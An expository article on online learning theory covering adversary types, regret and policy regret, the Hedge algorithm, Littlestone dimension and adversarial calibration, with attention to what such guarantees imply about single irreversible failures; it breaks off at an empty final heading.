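# Online learning guarantees for adversarially chosen inputs, and what they say about single catastrophic failures

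## What can be promised when an adversary chooses the inputs

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies prediction one step at a time. A learner receives an input, answers, sees the right answer, and adjusts before the next input. Statistical learning instead separates training from testing and assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed source. In his foreword to Orabona's standard textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi identifies that assumption as the difference between the two theories. In online learning, the data may come from any source, including an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and wants it to fail. The idea has its roots in game theory. In 1957 the statistician James Hannan designed a randomised strategy for repeated games whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed action.

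Theorems in this field usually give a sequence-level guarantee, meaning a bound on a total or an average over all the steps that holds for every possible sequence of data. This is a strong guarantee when spammers, fraudsters or attackers supply the inputs, but an acceptable total can still include one terrible item. For a catastrophe, meaning a failure whose harm nobody can undo, it matters which total the theorem bounds and what the theorem assumes about the worst item.

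### The repeated game

Play runs for T rounds, and T is the horizon. In each round t:

1. An input x_t arrives, say an email.
2. The learner gives an answer, which may be a label, a probability or a set of candidate labels.
3. The outcome y_t becomes known (spam or not spam), at least in the basic version of the game.
4. The learner incurs a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the answer was.
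5. The learner updates its rule for the next round.

The adversary is whatever produces the inputs and outcomes. It need not be malicious, and can be the weather or a stock market, because the theory includes no assumptions about how the data arise. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, gives online spam filtering as a natural case, because the data there come from people working against the filter.

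The whole framework depends on the cap on the loss in step 4. Hazan explains that without a cap, the adversary could make the first loss enormous and each later one smaller, and the learner could never make up for round one however well it played afterwards. The theory therefore excludes, by assumption, a first mistake from which the learner cannot recover.

### What the adversary has seen

An oblivious adversary chooses all its inputs and outcomes before round 1. It may use random numbers and may know the learner's algorithm, but it doesn't react to the learner's answers. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an adaptive adversary as one that chooses at the start of each round, after seeing the learner's answers from all earlier rounds. *Quantum Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization* (2020) lists a third, stronger type, the "completely adaptive" adversary,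 which sees the learner's current answer before it sets the loss. Replayed weather records are oblivious. A spammer who rewords a message until it gets through is adaptive, and one who can also read the filter's random-number generator comes close to being completely adaptive.

Against the third grade of adversary, which sees each answer and then declares the opposite correct, a yes-or-no learner errs in all T rounds. One of the two constant rules, "always yes" or "always no", errs in at most half of them. Randomising helps only if the adversary has to move before it sees the result of the coin toss. A learner that never randomises lacks this protection even against an oblivious adversary, because anyone who knows the algorithm can compute its answers in advance. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) credits a 1965 paper by Cover with the general result that, when no rule in the reference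 class is perfect, a learner must randomise or else fall behind the best rule by an amount that grows in proportion to T. This does not carry over to all numerical answers. In Orabona's opening example, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 and is penalised by the squared distance from the true one. It can keep pace with the best constant guess even if the adversary picks the number after seeing the guess. The learner can limit its loss in any round by guessing 0.5, which is never more than 0.5 from the true number, and a yes-or-no learner has no such middle option.

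An adaptive adversary is often not much harder to handle than an oblivious one. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) points out that the two are equivalent for a learner that does not randomise, and gives a simple way to convert a randomised learner's guarantee against an oblivious adversary into one against an adaptive adversary. The conversion runs T copies of the algorithm, each with its own random seed, and uses copy t's answer in round t. By then the adversary has seen answers only from copies 1 to t−1, so its choices cannot depend on copy t's randomness, and the bound on expected loss relative to the best rule carries over unchanged. This requires enough computation to run T copies, and each copy has to learn from rounds in which another copy answered. Other settings do have a small gap. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that classifies n given items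 in an order of its own choosing, and shows that fixing the true labels in advance improves the bound on mistakes by a factor of √log n.

Adaptive adversaries cause a more serious problem with what the bound means. The usual measure, regret, is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, with both measured on the same sequence. If the adversary chose that sequence in response to the learner's answers, the fixed rule would have faced a different one. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a short example. All losses in round 1 are zero. From round 2 onwards, every action has loss 1 if the learner's first action was a particular action y, and loss 0 otherwise. A learner that plays y first with probability p has an expected total loss of about pT over T rounds. Its regret is still zero, because in each round every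 action has the same loss. If it had played a different action first, it would have lost nothing.

Arora and colleagues call the shortfall against that counterfactual history policy regret, and they prove that no learner can keep it from growing in proportion to T against every adaptive adversary. If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than m, and its policy regret then grows only like T^(2/3) when it chooses among a fixed number of actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. That seems too harsh when the learner's answers don't affect later inputs, as with rain forecasts. The objection holds when an action changes what happens next. The example is a simple model of an irreversible mistake, because the learner ruins itself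 in round 1 and its ordinary regret is still zero.

### Sampled inputs and selected inputs

Most statistical guarantees assume something about how the data arise. The data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if every item comes from the same distribution and no item affects another. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that every ordering of the sequence be equally probable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since each card dealt changes what remains.

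*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a method whose guarantee assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. For each input, the method produces a prediction set, a set of possible answers that covers if it contains the true answer and misses otherwise. The method needs a fitted model and 99 examples that were not used to fit it. Each example gets a conformity score, which measures how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction (for a numerical answer, the size of the error will do). The threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the prediction set for a new input contains every answer that scores no higher. If the new example is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the set covers with probability at least 90%,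 however poor the model is. An adversary who searches for inputs on which the model does badly breaks this assumption. The new score can then rank last every time, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

A second example shows that a failure rate measured on random inputs can be far below the rate on inputs an adversary selects. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. From earlier data, the learner knows the threshold is between 0.49 and 0.50, so it errs at most 1% of the time on inputs drawn uniformly at random. Now an adversary sends 0.495, waits for the learner's answer, and declares the other answer correct. This halves the interval that could contain the threshold, and the adversary can repeat the process indefinitely by sending the midpoint of the remaining interval. After T rounds, a learner that does not randomise has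 made T errors, and randomising only reduces this to at least T/2 in expectation if the adversary always picks the answer the learner is less likely to give. In both cases, some threshold still fits every outcome. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) uses a similar construction to prove that the problem it studies is unsolvable without further assumptions.

The adversary's choices are allowed in the realizable setting, where some rule in the class must fit all the data. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) notes that the adversary need not settle on that rule beforehand, as long as one exists at the end. The 1% failure rate depended on both the learner and how its inputs were sampled. When a different process supplies the inputs, the same learner can fail on anything from none to all of them.

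*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a compromise between the two extremes, the σ-smooth adversary. This adversary chooses a distribution for each input rather than the input itself, and the distribution may give no region more than 1/σ times its share under uniform sampling. With σ = 0.1, the doubtful interval in the example can receive at most 10% of the inputs, and this limit falls as the interval shrinks, so the halving attack soon stops working. An attacker who can type the exact input is not smooth in this sense, and whether other real attackers are is an empirical question.

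### The coin-flip argument

If a learner must commit to a single answer in each round, no theorem can guarantee that it makes few errors, say at most 1%, on every sequence. Suppose each outcome is a fair coin flip. The learner's answer in round t can depend on everything that happened before, but coin t is independent of all of it, so the chance of an error is exactly one half whatever the learner does. Over T rounds, the expected number of errors is T/2. With k equally likely labels, it is (1 − 1/k)T. Plaut and colleagues give this argument in one sentence to explain why an unconstrained adversary makes the problem hopeless.

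More data, a better model and more computing power do not change this. The adversary does not need to adapt to the learner, since it can flip all its coins before play begins. It does not need to be random either, because if the learner makes T/2 errors on average over all sequences of flips, its expected number of errors must be at least T/2 on some particular sequence. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) uses the same step to go from a random sequence of labels to an adversary that chooses them deterministically.

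A learner may do very well on real data, where outcomes are not coin flips, but a guarantee for every sequence must also cover coin flips. Restricting the adversary helps only if the restriction applies to the outcomes. *Online Learning* (2011), a study of stochastic and constrained adversaries, proves lower bounds that hold whenever the constraints still allow independent, evenly random labels. A promise of few errors in absolute terms must therefore either assume something about the outcomes or change what counts as an error.

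### Three promises that remain

Coin flips defeat every fixed rule as well, and this opens the first way out. Over 10,000 flips a learner expects 5,000 errors, while the better of "always heads" and "always tails" makes about 4,960, because one side usually comes up a little more often. The learner has failed half the time but trails the best constant rule by only about 40 errors. So one can promise to do nearly as well as the best fixed rule, which means a bound on

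Regret_T = Σ_t ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) − min_h Σ_t ℓ(h(x_t), y_t),

where ŷ_t is the learner's answer, ℓ is the loss and h ranges over a class of fixed rules. Orabona reaches this formula from the i.i.d. case. If the numbers in his guessing game came from a known distribution, the best guess would be its mean, and the cost per round would be the variance. The sensible score is then the excess over that cost. Take the distribution away, put the best constant guess in hindsight in place of the mean, and the excess becomes regret. The usual goal is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Hedge, an algorithm that keeps a weight on each rule and shrinks the weights of rules that do badly, achieves this for any finite list of rules.

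Low regret is impossible if the class of rules is too rich, though. In the threshold game, the best rule made no errors and the learner never stopped making them, so the learner's regret was as large as possible. Whether low regret is achievable depends on the Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some rule in the class makes none. For thresholds on an interval, d is infinite. When d is finite, *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proves that the best achievable regret is of order √(dT).

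The second promise, calibration, applies to learners that state probabilities. If a forecaster says "50%" before each of 10,000 fair coin flips, close to 5,000 will land heads, so the stated probability matches the observed frequency even though the forecaster knows nothing about any single flip. Calibration error measures the total gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, with forecasts grouped by the probability stated. Keeping it small is easy for coin flips, but hard against an adversary that studies a weather forecaster's habits and makes it rain whenever those habits lead to a low stated chance of rain.

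Under the third promise, the learner may give wider answers. Suppose the target error rate, α, is 10%. On 80% of the flips the learner answers "heads or tails", which cannot be wrong, and on the other 20% it guesses. Half the guesses miss, so the overall error rate is 10% on data that nobody can predict, but four out of five answers carry no information. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that, with arbitrary sequences, the best one can generally hope for is long-run coverage, in which the fraction of rounds covered approaches 1 − α as T grows. The standard way to get it is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which widens the prediction sets after a miss and narrows them after a hit.

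### Questions for a judge of such a guarantee

To interpret a guarantee, a reader first needs to know which quantity it bounds. A learner with low regret can still err about 30% of the time if the best rule in its comparison class errs 30% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster may not help distinguish one case from another. The reader also needs to know which adversary the guarantee assumes. A bound for oblivious adversaries may fail when users can probe a randomised learner, and a regret bound against an adaptive adversary does not account for how the learner's own actions affected later rounds.

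In the game above, the learner sees every outcome, but Cesa-Bianchi's foreword describes two settings with less feedback. Under bandit feedback, the learner finds out only whether its own answer was right. Under selective feedback, it finds out only in some rounds. A spam filter, for example, gets user reports only on emails that reach the inbox, because users never see the rest. An update rule that changes only after a miss cannot react to misses that nobody reports.

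Useless answers can satisfy the bound. A learner that gives the set of all labels in 99 rounds out of 100 and the empty set in the hundredth has an error rate of exactly 1% without looking at any input. The set of all labels is a fallback answer, meaning one that can never count as an error, as are a refusal and a safe stop. When a system meets its target, it is worth checking how often it relies on fallback answers.

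The failures that the bound permits are better counted than expressed as a rate. An error rate of 1% over a million rounds allows 10,000 errors, and the average does not restrict when they occur or on which inputs. Plaut and colleagues observe that the goal of sublinear regret implicitly assumes that no single error is fatal, since the learner may make any number of costly mistakes as long as the average shortfall vanishes. They instead score the learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so one certain catastrophe reduces the score to zero. They also let the learner ask a mentor, a trusted supervisor, what to do.

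## Bounding total loss against the best fixed rule

Suppose a learner has N rules to choose from, say N spam filters, and aims for low regret against the best of them. Write ℓ_t(i) for the loss of rule i in round t, L_T(i) for the rule's total over T rounds, and m_t for the learner's expected loss in round t. The expected regret is then

Σ_t m_t − min_i L_T(i).

Regret can be negative, because a learner that switches between rules at the right moments can beat every one of them.

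### When one rule is perfect

The problem is easiest when one of the N rules never errs and the learner only has to find it. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) begins with a learner that follows any rule that agrees with all past outcomes. Each error eliminates at least one rule, so the learner makes at most N − 1 errors, and it can make that many. Suppose rule i marks mail as spam only if it comes from sender i, and the learner follows the lowest-numbered rule not yet eliminated. If senders 1 to N write in turn and only sender N is a spammer, the learner wrongly blocks the first N − 1 senders.

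The halving algorithm predicts by majority vote of the surviving rules. When the vote is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the learner eliminates the wrong ones. After M errors at most N/2^M rules remain. The perfect rule is always among them, so N/2^M is at least 1 and M is at most log₂ N. With 1,000 rules the learner makes at most 9 errors, and with a million at most 19, however many rounds there are.

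This bound holds even if the learner doesn't randomize and the adversary sees each answer before declaring the outcome, as long as some rule on the list fits every declared outcome. But it doesn't limit when the errors occur. An adversary can send a million messages on which the surviving rules agree, then one on which they disagree.

Halving fails when no rule is perfect. It eliminates each rule, including the best one, at its first error, so the list is empty once every rule has erred.

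### Hedge and its proof

Hedge never eliminates a rule. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, credits the method to Vovk (1990) and to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). It works as follows:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw one rule at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and follow it.
3. When the outcome arrives, work out the loss of every rule, including those not drawn, and multiply each rule's weight by e^(−γ × loss).

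After T rounds, rule i has weight e^(−γL_T(i)), where γ is the step size, so the weight depends only on the rule's total loss.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at N. In round t, W changes by a factor equal to the average of e^(−γ × loss) over the learner's random draw. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, applies to any random quantity that lies between 0 and 1. If its mean is m_t, that average is at most e^(−γm_t + γ²/8). Over T rounds this gives

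W_final ≤ N · exp(−γ Σ_t m_t + γ²T/8).

The total weight also cannot be smaller than the weight of the best rule, which is exp(−γ min_i L_T(i)). Put the two together, take logarithms and divide by γ:

Σ_t m_t − min_i L_T(i) ≤ (ln N)/γ + γT/8.

The learner's expected loss in each round lowers the total weight, which can never fall below the best rule's weight. The learner can therefore lose a lot only if the best rule does too. The step size γ = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and the bound becomes √(T ln N / 2). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) attributes the bound in this form to Freund and Schapire, who named Hedge. The textbook's main proof uses a cruder inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma and gets a bound twice as large.

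The proof assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so they may come from an adversary that reacts to every earlier answer.

With 10 rules and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 reduces a rule's weight by about 4%. A rule whose total loss is 100 more than the leader's has about 1/73 of the leader's weight. The expected regret is at most √(10,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 107, so if the best rule has a total loss of 3,000, the learner's expected total loss is at most about 3,107. The number of rules has little effect because the bound depends on its logarithm, and a million rules would raise the bound only to 263. More rounds raise the bound on total regret but lower the average per round. Over a million rounds, the bound for 10 rules is 1,073, or about 0.1% per round, compared with 1.1% over 10,000 rounds.

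These bounds apply to expected loss, but an operator gets only one run of the random draws. A standard inequality for sums of such draws shows that, over 10,000 rounds, the actual loss exceeds the expected loss by more than about 152 with probability at most 1%. A learner with a low total loss can still have a systematic fault, such as erring whenever it gives one particular answer. Swap regret detects that fault by measuring regret separately over the rounds where the learner gave each answer. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) connects swap regret to the coverage of prediction sets.

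### Why regret must grow with √T

No algorithm can guarantee much better results than Hedge, and coin flips again show why. If the adversary sets every rule's loss in each round to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, the luckiest of the N rules has a lower total loss, on average, than any learner. According to the textbook, this gap is √(T ln N / 2) in the limit of many rules and rounds, which matches Hedge's upper bound, including the constant.

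With only 10 rules, the luckiest beats the average by about 77 over 10,000 rounds, so the best possible guarantee lies between 77 and Hedge's 107. Wherever it falls in that range, the learner's total shortfall against an unrestricted adversary keeps growing with T.

### Infinitely many rules

When N is infinite, ln N is too, so the bound above guarantees nothing. Unequal starting weights sometimes fix this. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) describes Hedge with an arbitrary positive starting weight σ_i for each rule, where the weights sum to 1. The same proof then bounds the learner's loss relative to rule i, with ln(1/σ_i) in place of ln N. On an endless numbered list with σ_i = 1/2^i, the bound against rule 20 is about the same as the bound against the best of a million equally weighted rules. Still, no single bound covers the whole list, because the adversary can arrange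 for the best rule to be very far down.

Whether a single bound exists depends on the Littlestone dimension, and a small example shows how to work it out. Take four threshold rules, where the rule with threshold a answers "yes" to every input x that is at least a, and a is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The adversary first sends x = 2, and its next input depends on the outcome it declares:

| Outcome at x = 2 | Next input | Outcome there | Threshold that fits both |
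|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | yes | 1 |
| yes | 1 | no | 2 |
| no | 3 | yes | 3 |
| no | 3 | no | 4 |

This is a mistake tree of depth 2. Whatever the learner answers, the adversary declares the opposite and moves down the matching branch, and at the end some rule in the class fits all the declared answers. The Littlestone dimension d is the depth of the deepest tree in which every path from root to leaf fits some rule in the class. If such trees exist at every depth, d is infinite. A depth-3 tree has eight paths, each needing a different rule, and this class has only four rules, so d is 2 here.

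A deterministic learner can hold its errors to d by a refinement of halving. For each input, it splits the surviving rules into those that answer "yes" and those that answer "no", and gives the answer of the group with the larger dimension. If an error left the survivors' dimension unchanged, both groups would have that same dimension, and joining their two trees under the current input would give a tree one level deeper than that dimension allows. So every error lowers the dimension by at least one. The dimension is named after Littlestone (1988, *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*). *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) stresses that d exactly matches the best mistake bound only for deterministic learners, and only if some rule is perfect. Randomising can at best roughly halve the errors, since an adversary that picks a random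 path down the tree forces d/2 errors on average.

An infinite class can have a small dimension. One example is the class of rules that answer "yes" only at a single point a, with one rule for each a between 0 and 1. The learner answers "no" until its first error, which reveals a, so it errs at most once and d is 1. For thresholds on the same interval, the midpoint attack described earlier gives trees of any depth, so d is infinite.

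Rounding thresholds to 2^64 possible values reduces d to 64, but regret then compares the learner only with the rounded rules. An adversary can choose all its inputs from one gap between neighbouring values, so that each rounded rule gives the same answer to all of them. The best rounded rule may then err on half the rounds, and a learner with low regret against it may do about as badly.

Hedge can still be made to work for finite d when no rule is perfect. If the deterministic learner described above runs on a fixed sequence of inputs with the answers that some rule h gives, it errs at most d times. A simulated expert that knew those rounds in advance and reversed the learner's answer in each would reproduce h exactly. Since the rounds are not known in advance, the construction creates one expert for every possible choice of at most d rounds out of T and runs Hedge over all of them. With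 d = 2 and T = 10,000, there are about 50 million experts, and the regret is at most about 298. The number of experts grows roughly like T^d, so the construction proves that low regret is possible but is impractical for large d. Its regret bound also includes an extra logarithmic factor in T, which *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* removed, closing a gap open since 2009.

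Sublinear regret is possible if and only if d is finite, a classical result restated in *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026). Plaut and colleagues use the same condition for a learner that can ask a mentor for help.

### Step size, horizon and the hidden draw

If the step size γ is too small, the (ln N)/γ term in Hedge's bound is large because bad rules keep their weight for too long. If γ is too large, the γT/8 term is large because the learner reacts too strongly to each round's losses. An infinite step size gives "follow the leader", in which the learner always uses the rule with the lowest total loss so far. An adversary can easily defeat this learner by making rule A lose 0.5 and rule B lose 0 in round 1, then making the current leader lose 1 and the other rule lose 0 in every later round. The lead switches after every round, so the learner loses 1 in every round after the first, while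 each rule loses in only about half of them.

Moderate errors in γ increase the bound only modestly. A step size twice or half the best value raises it by a quarter, from 107 to 134 in the example. A step size ten times too large or too small multiplies it by about five.

The best step size depends on T, which an operator may not know. One remedy is the doubling trick, which restarts Hedge in periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, using the step size for each period's length. The textbook bounds the resulting regret by about 3.4 times the bound for a known T. Shrinking the step size as 2√(ln N / t) is simpler and gives a smaller bound, √(T ln N) for every T. For 10 rules and 10,000 rounds, the regret bounds are 366 with doubling, 152 with the shrinking step size and 107 with T known in advance.

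*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) adapts the step size to the data. The learner tracks a quantity Δ during play and restarts with a smaller step when Δ grows past preset levels. The resulting bound depends on Δ instead of T. If Δ is at least 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual regret, not only its expectation, is at most 12√(Δ ln N) + 2 ln(1/δ). Because the constant 12 is large, this improves on a bound in terms of T only when Δ is far smaller than T.

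The proof also requires the adversary to fix each round's losses before it sees the random draw. The quantity m_t averages the losses over the draw. The algebra about m_t always holds, but m_t equals the learner's expected loss only if the losses do not depend on the draw. An adversary that sees the draw can give the chosen rule a loss of 1 and all the others 0 in every round. The learner then loses all 10,000 rounds. The 10 rules' losses total 10,000, so the best rule loses at most 1,000, and the regret is at least 9,000.

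In practice, the learner's random draw of a rule can leak without anyone noticing. An attacker can compute it from a copy of the system and its random seed, or infer it by probing a filter that draws a rule once a day and keeps using it. If the learner may answer with a number and the loss is convex, as squared error is, it can avoid the random draw by answering with the weighted average of the rules' answers, because the loss of that average is never more than the weighted average of the rules' losses.

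### One round that costs a million

The bound of 107 assumes that no single loss exceeds 1. If losses can be as large as B, the learner can divide them by B before running Hedge, and multiplying the resulting regret bound by B gives B√(T ln N / 2). The bound is proportional to the width of the range, so it doubles when losses between 0 and 1 are replaced by rewards between −1 and 1. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) repeats the proof for such rewards, accounting for the change of scale.

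Now suppose that the loss is at most 1 unit in each of 9,999 rounds and can reach a million in one other round. With B equal to a million, the bound is about 107 million units. The worst possible total loss is just over 1 million, so every learner satisfies the bound, including one that incurs the maximum loss in every round. The rescaling also means that the learner learns almost nothing from ordinary rounds. A rule that loses 1 unit in all 9,999 of them keeps more than 99.9% of the weight of a rule that loses nothing.

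A more careful version of the proof uses each round's own range, which replaces T with the sum of the squared ranges. The bound falls to about 1.07 million, which is still more than the largest possible total loss.

A better algorithm would not solve this. Suppose each of the 10 rules flips a fair coin in the high-loss round, losing a million on heads and nothing on tails. Every learner then has an expected loss of half a million in that round, while at least one of the 10 rules almost certainly loses nothing. Hedge cuts the weights of the rules that failed only after the loss. The theorem that average regret goes to zero assumes a cap on losses, so it does not protect against the high-loss round.

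*Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) drops the cap and assumes a bounded moment, which is a limit on the average of the loss raised to some power 1 + ε. If ε is 1 and the limit is 1, a loss of a million is allowed, but its probability in any round can be at most one in a trillion. This assumption is useful for noisy data with occasional extremes. If an adversary can trigger a disaster at will, the one-in-a-trillion limit needs a justification that the algorithm doesn't provide.

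### Inputs that another rule would have changed

Regret compares the learner with each rule on the inputs that occurred, which can hide a complete failure. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives an example, restated here in terms of job applicants. There are many certificates, and rule i accepts only applicants who hold certificate i. A qualified applicant holds none, but will get whichever one the employer accepts. If the employer used any single rule, she would get the matching certificate and be correctly hired. The halving algorithm instead takes a majority vote, and because only one rule accepts each certificate, the vote accepts nobody. The applicant therefore gets no certificate, and the employer wrongly rejects her. No rule is eliminated, because each would have been right by itself, so the same error recurs in every round.

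Ordinary regret is zero in this example because it holds the applicant's lack of certificates fixed. Every rule then also rejects her, so every rule makes as many errors as the learner.

Policy regret, introduced by Arora and colleagues, makes the comparison that the employer cares about. Write the loss in round t as f_t(a_1, …, a_t), a function of all the learner's actions so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner with f_t(a_1, …, a_(t−1), y), in which the adversary responds to the learner's real history and the learner secretly plays y in this one round. Policy regret compares it with f_t(y, …, y), in which the learner has played y from the start:

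Policy regret = E[Σ_t f_t(a_1, …, a_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can exploit the ordinary definition of regret by finding an action that makes the adversary impose a loss of 1 on everything in the next round, then repeating it forever. Its regret stays constant, the best possible result, but it has learned only to make the alternatives look bad. Arora and colleagues also describe a less contrived adversary, which copies the computations of EXP3, a version of Hedge for learners that see only their own loss, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 plays it. EXP3's total loss then grows in proportion to T, while playing any single action throughout would lose far less. Similarly, a road can fill up because a navigation app recommends it.

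The block method described earlier works against an adversary that remembers only the last m rounds. With blocks of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m, and one update per block, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R(J) is the algorithm's ordinary regret bound over J rounds. The first term is there because each block counts as one round whose loss is τ times as large. The second covers the first m rounds of each block, when the adversary still remembers the previous action, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Take a million rounds, 10 actions and a memory of 5 rounds. With blocks of 100 rounds, and the EXP3 bound that Arora and colleagues use, the three terms are about 127,000, 50,000 and 100. The learner may lose 0.18 per round more than the best constant action, which is a real guarantee but a weak one. The method also depends on the adversary forgetting.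 Irreversible damage in round 1 affects every later round, so m is as large as T and no block is long enough.

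## Issuing probabilities that stay calibrated against an adversary

Low regret guarantees only that a learner does nearly as well as the best rule in its comparison class. Calibration needs no comparison class, because it compares the learner's stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

### Measuring the gap

In each round the forecaster states a probability that some event, say rain, will happen, and then sees whether it does. For each probability p that the forecaster has used, let n_p be the number of rounds in which it stated p, and m_p the number of those rounds in which it rained. The calibration error is

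CalErr_T = Σ_p |m_p − p·n_p|.

A forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on five days and an 80% chance on five others. These forecasts imply one rainy day in the first group and four in the second. If rain falls on two days in the first group and three in the second, each group is off by 1, so the calibration error is 2, or 0.2 per day. Without grouping the days by forecast, the error would be zero, because the ten forecasts add up to 5 and rain fell on five days.

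Low calibration error does not imply accuracy. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. A forecaster who says 100% throughout the first half and 0% throughout the second is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day.

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

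Suppose the forecaster does not randomise, and the adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Let n_p be the number of rounds with forecast p. If p is below 0.5, it rains in all of these rounds, so the gap between the actual and predicted number of rainy rounds is n_p(1 − p), which is more than n_p/2. If p is 0.5 or more, it rains in none of them, so the gap is p·n_p, which is at least n_p/2. Adding up the gaps for all forecasts gives a calibration error of at least T/2 over T rounds. An oblivious adversary can do the same, as it can with any learner that does not randomise.

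No deterministic forecaster can keep its calibration error growing more slowly than T against an adversary, a result that later authors credit to both Oakes and the statistician A. P. Dawid. Oakes proved an early form of it in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), a reply to Dawid's work on how a Bayesian forecaster should expect to perform, and Dawid published a comment in the same journal volume. Always forecasting a 50% chance of rain, the safe choice under squared loss, does not help, because the calibration error is T/2 if it never rains.

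### Randomising, and where T^(2/3) comes from

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can make the average calibration error per round converge to zero against any adversary that chooses the outcome before seeing the current forecast. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, reports that several journals rejected their paper outright because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper was published seven years after the technical report.

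Hart's own proof starts with an easier problem. Imagine that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, and so knows the chance of rain each day given everything that has happened. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into N equal cells and announces the midpoint of the cell that contains today's chance. Two kinds of error remain:

- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), which adds up to at most T/(2N).
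- Luck makes the number of rainy days in a cell differ from its expected value by about ½√n or less, where n is the number of rounds in that cell. Over N cells this comes to at most ½√(NT), with the worst case when the rounds are spread evenly.

More cells reduce the rounding error, but they leave fewer rounds in each cell to average out luck. The two errors are equal at N = T^(1/3) cells, where they sum to T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 100 cells, with 5,000 units of error from rounding and 5,000 from luck, or an average error of 0.01 per round.

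The forecaster does not know the adversary's strategy, but von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it does not need to. In games with finitely many strategies where both players may randomise, the theorem implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the adversary's strategies, it also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. Hart points out that this inference does not hold in general, since every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children. It also fails without randomisation, so the theorem does not help a deterministic forecaster.

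The minimax proof shows that a forecasting strategy exists without producing one. Foster published an explicit procedure in 1999, and *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), by Foster and Hart, develops the idea further. In outline it works like this:

1. For each of the N cells, keep a record of how often it rained when the forecast was that cell's midpoint.
2. If some cell's observed frequency lies inside the cell, or the cell is still unused, forecast its midpoint.
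3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring cells where the frequency is above the top edge of the lower cell and below the bottom edge of the upper cell. Such a pair must exist, because a frequency cannot be below 0 in the lowest cell or above 1 in the highest.
4. Let A be the surplus of rainy days in the lower cell, compared with the edge that the two cells share, and B the shortfall in the upper cell. Forecast the lower midpoint with probability B/(A + B) and the upper one otherwise.

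Suppose the shared edge is 0.3, A is 6 and B is 2. The forecaster picks the lower cell with probability 1/4. If it rains, a lower forecast raises A by 0.7 and an upper forecast reduces B by 0.7. To first order, A² rises by ¼ × 2 × 6 × 0.7 = 2.1 on average, and B² falls by ¾ × 2 × 2 × 0.7 = 2.1. If it stays dry, the changes cancel in the same way. Each round therefore adds only the square of a single step, at most 1, so the sum of the squared surpluses and shortfalls over all cells is at most T in expectation. The expected total of the surpluses and shortfalls themselves is then at most √(NT). The observed frequency can also differ from the midpoint by half a cell's width, which adds T/(2N). With a million rounds and 100 cells the bound is 15,000, 50% more than Hart's figure. The procedure needs only a few additions and comparisons per cell in each round.

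The underlying tool is Blackwell's approachability theorem, a version of the minimax theorem for games whose payoffs are vectors. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) uses it to extend the result from two outcomes, such as rain or no rain, to any finite number.

As with Hedge, the adversary must choose the outcome before it sees the random draw. Otherwise it can again make it rain whenever the forecast is below one half. This timing requirement may not hold for a published probability that a bank will fail, because depositors may react to it.

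### How small the error can be

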